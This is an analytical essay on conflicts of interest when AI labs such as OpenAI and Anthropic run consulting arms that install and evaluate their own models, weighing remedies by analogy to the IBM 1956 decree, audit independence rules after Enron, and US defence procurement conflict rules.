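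The 1956 decree's rule on names might do harm if a government copied it today. The decree kept IBM's name off its subsidiary because the name would have drawn customers away from rival bureaus. But a clinic manager who hires "Ode with Anthropic" at least knows which lab is behind the advice and can discount it. Under a neutral name, a less careful client might mistake the engineers for independent consultants.

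The rule on staff would change more. 赵, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was temporarily lending some of its in-house engineers to the Deployment Company. The Deployment Company's technology chief, Arnaud Fournier, had led OpenAI's team of more than 100 such engineers for four years. The 1956 rule would end the loans, though Fournier could still move if he left OpenAI. An engineer who expects to return to OpenAI has a reason to keep its managers happy, whoever pays the salary during the loan. In a joint release, Anthropic (2026) and its partners described "engineering and partnership resources" from the lab within their new firm's team. The rule would make the partnership staff choose one employer too, whatever their work there.

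A literal ban on taking orders would be hard to apply, because an engineer who connects a clinic to Claude is in effect placing an order for Claude. Hornstein described Ode as looking to boost Claude's growth among businesses. In a workable version, the client would order the model directly from whichever lab it chose, and the lab could not pay the services arm for the order.

Another part of the decree dealt better with this kind of bias. IBM preferred leasing its machines to selling them, and the decree, as printed in the Trade Regulation Reporter, required it to pay its salesmen at least as much for a sale as for a lease. A lab could likewise pay its engineers and their managers the same whether they recommended its model, a rival's or a redesigned form. The lab would still lose profit if the clinic group bought nothing, but the people advising the group would not lose pay.

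The decree's ban also applied in only one direction, because IBM's salesmen could still bring customers to the subsidiary. When IBM set up a later service company in 1991 and said it would follow the same rules, the research firm INPUT thought the company's success depended on whether IBM's sales force was willing to use it, and wrote that IBM's commission plan would have to encourage that. A modern rule that let a lab's salespeople recommend its services arm would have the same gap.

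Equal access matters most to firms that might replace the lab's engineers. OpenAI promotes its engineers' insight into coming models, and a rule like IBM's would require it to share the same insight with every consultancy that installs its models. Partner programmes don't promise equal access, because they rank their members. *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026) described a three-tier programme, though OpenAI's partner chief, Colleen Kapase, said there was room for firms of every size.

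In 1995 the Justice Department gave a reason to limit equal-access rules. It argued that IBM could not gain for long by favouring its own service company with products that rivals could easily buy elsewhere. Similarly, a consultancy that OpenAI denied information could build its next project on Claude. It could not do that for a client whose existing system runs on OpenAI's models, so equal access is most useful after a client is locked in. Equal access could also deprive clients of useful advice, because a lab that had to tell thousands of partners about an unreleased model might tell nobody.

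The 1956 rule on prices was meant to stop IBM from subsidising its bureaus out of its machine business. Suppose the Deployment Company charged the clinic group $1.2 million for a build that cost $1.6 million. Its investors would be protected because OpenAI guarantees their return, and OpenAI would recover the $0.4 million loss in a little over three months from its profit on the group's use of its models. The rule would have forbidden that price unless a competitor was also offering it.

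Nobody fully tested whether IBM's subsidiary followed these rules. The decree was stricter about machine sales. In any suit over the sales rules between two and ten years after the judgment, IBM had to prove that it had complied. Similar rules for an AI lab's services subsidiary would need to put the same burden of proof on the lab, because clients and regulators can't easily find out what a lab tells its own engineers.

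Even a subsidiary that followed every rule would be evaluating systems it had installed, and its owner would still profit from a favorable evaluation, as IBM did.

### A ban on judging one's own installations

This remedy would let a lab's engineers recommend, build and test a system, but would require an outsider to make the final decision on whether it was good enough. The engineers would hand over their test cases and logs, and the outsider would run the system on cases the engineers had never seen. Accounting has the longest experience with this kind of rule.

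In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to a record of the meeting, Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron collapsed that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

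Andersen could easily have afforded to lose Enron, which brought in well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, but David Duncan, the partner who ran the account, could not. This weakens the argument that Accenture can judge Claude fairly because Anthropic provides a small share of its income. A firm's size protects its evaluators only if their own pay and careers don't depend on the client. The Enron case is less clear as evidence against consulting, since the audit fee alone was large enough to make Andersen want to keep the client.

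Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling their audit clients consulting services such as bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial systems. Audit firms may still do tax work for these clients if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

Researchers disagree about whether consulting made audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied fees that US companies had just begun to disclose. Companies that spent relatively more on their auditor's other services were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, and they made larger discretionary accounting adjustments. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reworked the analysis in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* and found that much of the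 result depended on the method of controlling for company performance.

Auditors may have to warn that a client in financial trouble could fail. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give this warning. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax work from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors knew them better.

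An auditor's reason to stay quiet is the work it hopes to get next, so fees already earned may be the wrong thing to measure. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) tested this in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*. Before the 2002 ban, they found signs of weaker audits at some clients that bought more consulting the following year, but they did not find them afterwards. This is some support for the ban, though other reforms across the accounting industry that year could explain the change.

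These studies cannot measure undiscovered errors, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that buy little. Together, the studies provide weak evidence that selling consulting to an audit client harms the average audit. An engineer who evaluates a system he or she built has a more direct conflict of interest than most of these auditors, who check accounts that the client prepared. The closest accounting parallel is a firm that designs a client's financial system and then audits the figures that system produces, and even there Kinney and colleagues found no consistent harm.

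In 2020 Britain's accounting regulator tried a middle course, asking the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from the rest of the business by 2024. Audit partners' pay was not supposed to depend on consulting profits. A similar rule would suit Accenture, which employs both evaluators and Claude consultants.

Certification bodies, which certify that a company or product meets a published standard, face a stricter ban. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a body that certifies companies' quality or security management systems may not sell advice on setting up such systems. Staff who have advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. The standard for product certification, ISO/IEC 17065, goes further and bars the body from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies. A lab's services arm would break several of these rules.

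Standards bodies have begun to apply these rules to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a company has sound procedures, not that a particular credit tool or note-writing system is accurate. The ban therefore protects the independence of a judgement about procedures, which is not mainly what clients of the labs' services arms need.

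### Advisers who may not build

US defence procurement is a closer parallel to AI deployment, because the government often relies on a contractor for advice on what to buy. In 1954 the Air Force hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering of its intercontinental missiles. The firm advised on other companies' designs and checked their work, and the Air Force barred it from making hardware for the same missiles.

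Aircraft makers objected anyway. They had to open their designs to a firm that might compete with them elsewhere and whose financial backer, Thompson Products, made aircraft parts. In 1958 the firm merged with Thompson Products to form what became TRW, and the missile advisers worked from a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, with the retired general James Doolittle as chairman. The complaints continued, and in 1959 a House committee recommended turning the subsidiary into a non-profit organisation. In 1960 the Air Force backed the founding of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that took over much of the advisory work. TRW could then compete to build spacecraft, and did so successfully.

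Neither a hardware ban nor a separate subsidiary with a respected chairman satisfied Ramo-Wooldridge's competitors. They complained about trade secrets and future contracts, however, and nobody showed that the company had given bad advice. The missile programmes it directed are usually counted as successes. The non-profit Aerospace Corporation faced less pressure from competitors to keep its costs down, and in 1965 another House panel criticised how it spent public money.

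In 1963 the Pentagon issued general rules on contractors' conflicts of interest, and versions of them now apply to most federal purchasing. A company that directs the engineering of a system without being responsible for the whole of it may not supply the system or its main parts. A company that writes the specification for a purchase usually can't bid on it. A company may not evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective. Agencies can waive the rules when they think that serves the government better. In 2022 Congress told regulators to add clearer definitions and examples, and since 2025 the government has been rewriting the whole purchasing regulation.

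A 2009 law goes further for large weapons programmes. A contractor that gives the Pentagon engineering advice on a weapon generally can't help build it, and neither can companies under the same ownership. A similar rule for AI would stop OpenAI from running a "focused diagnostic" for a bank and then selling it the model. Today's rules don't apply to a private clinic or bank, though a government hospital that bought AI would already have to consider them.

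A rule for AI should probably copy the exception in the defence rules that lets a company both design and build a system it takes full responsibility for. The government accepts a seller's opinion of its own design as long as the seller has to deliver a working product, and it insists on independence mainly for advice and evaluation. Under such a rule, Ode could build the clinic group's system if it bore the cost of failure, but someone else would choose the project and run the final test.

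Independent testers can miss errors when they don't test a system as it will be used. In April 1999, a Titan rocket put a military communications satellite into a useless orbit because someone had misplaced a decimal point by one place in the flight software. Outside testers had checked the software, but not with the numbers used in flight. Similarly, an assessor who tests Claude alone, or a copy of a clinic's system with standard settings, could miss errors in the clinic's own settings.

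### Selling the services business

Forcing a lab to sell its services business would remove most of the conflict of interest in the advice clients get, because an independent services firm loses far less than a lab does when a client decides not to deploy AI. Some of the conflict would return if the lab paid the firm commissions on model use, so a sale would need a ban on such commissions to work well.

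Who buys the business matters too. The obvious buyers of the Deployment Company would be its current investors, but OpenAI guarantees their return, so the guarantee would have to end with the sale. Anthropic could more easily sell its share of Ode to the other owners, but some of them, including GIC and General Atlantic, bought shares in Anthropic in 2025 and would still gain when clients used Claude.

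In 2009 Northrop Grumman, which makes aircraft and satellites, sold its advisory company TASC to a group of buyers that included General Atlantic for $1.65 billion. It sold because a new law on conflicts of interest in weapons programmes would have made it hard for the two companies to keep working for the same customers. The sale was easy because TASC gave advice and did not depend on Northrop's products. Ode and the Deployment Company depend much more on their labs, for engineers as well as models.

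The accounting firms' experience suggests that a separation may not last. In 1989 Andersen put its consultants into a separate unit, Andersen Consulting, but its auditors then built a competing consulting practice. Andersen Consulting broke away in 2000 and became Accenture. Ernst & Young sold its consulting arm to Capgemini that year, and PwC sold its own to IBM in 2002. Both accounting firms later rebuilt large consulting businesses.

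The consulting arms that separated from audit firms now have ties to AI labs. Accenture installs Claude and will evaluate it, and Capgemini is an investor in OpenAI's Deployment Company. Greiner (2026) reported in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* that IBM's consultants will install OpenAI's models with help from OpenAI-trained engineers. Leaving the audit firms removed one conflict of interest but did not prevent another.

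### What separation would cost

A lab's engineers know things about its models that outsiders don't, and clients pay partly for this knowledge. Fortune wrote that Anthropic's venture could undercut traditional consultants because it combined installing AI with owning the model. Some of that advantage would survive a ban on judging one's own work, because the engineers would stay in place. Most of it would be lost if the lab sold its services business. The accounting studies give a slight reason for caution about such a sale, since auditors who also did a client's tax work had fewer errors to correct later.

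Separation could also make repairs slower. Suppose the clinic group produces 1,000 notes a day, and a model update causes it to omit allergies from 2% of them. If the lab's own team finds the cause in two days, 40 notes will have the fault. If the clinic's builder, its cloud company and the lab need ten days to agree on the cause, 200 notes will. An equal-access rule could require labs to answer outside builders as quickly as their own, but an outsider still couldn't look inside the model.

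When a system fails, separate companies can blame one another. IBM's early customers wanted a single supplier partly for this reason, and the defence rules allow for the same need by exempting a contractor that is responsible for the whole system. A client can partly solve this problem by making one company responsible for the whole result, even if others supply the parts. But few independent builders would want to guarantee a model that the lab can change without asking them, unless the lab promised to keep old versions available.

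Contracts can also reduce lock-in without any separation. According to Le Fil IA, Ode's clients who own their software may resell it without paying a royalty, and LogicGate already sells its agent to other companies. This right to resell goes further than anything the 1956 decree required for the programs IBM wrote, and it did not require Anthropic to sell Ode.

The strongest objection to separation is that the firms replacing the labs' engineers might also favour one lab's models. Eliza, a New York consultancy that no frontier lab owns, builds only on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Stephen Garden, told Haranas (2026), in *Going ‘All In’ On OpenAI*, that changing models is fairly easy today but consultancies will settle on one supplier as their systems become more specialised. He had seen this happen with cloud companies. If he is right, a client of an independent builder will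 often get the same recommendation as a client of a lab.

Eliza still loses less than the Deployment Company when a client buys nothing, because it doesn't keep the profit on years of model use. But it is no better placed to tell a client that Claude would suit them better. Separation rules would improve advice only if they covered payments and exclusive deals between labs and builders as well as shareholdings. A law that made Anthropic sell Ode but ignored firms like Eliza would break up an arrangement that already installs rivals' models and leave in place one that never does.
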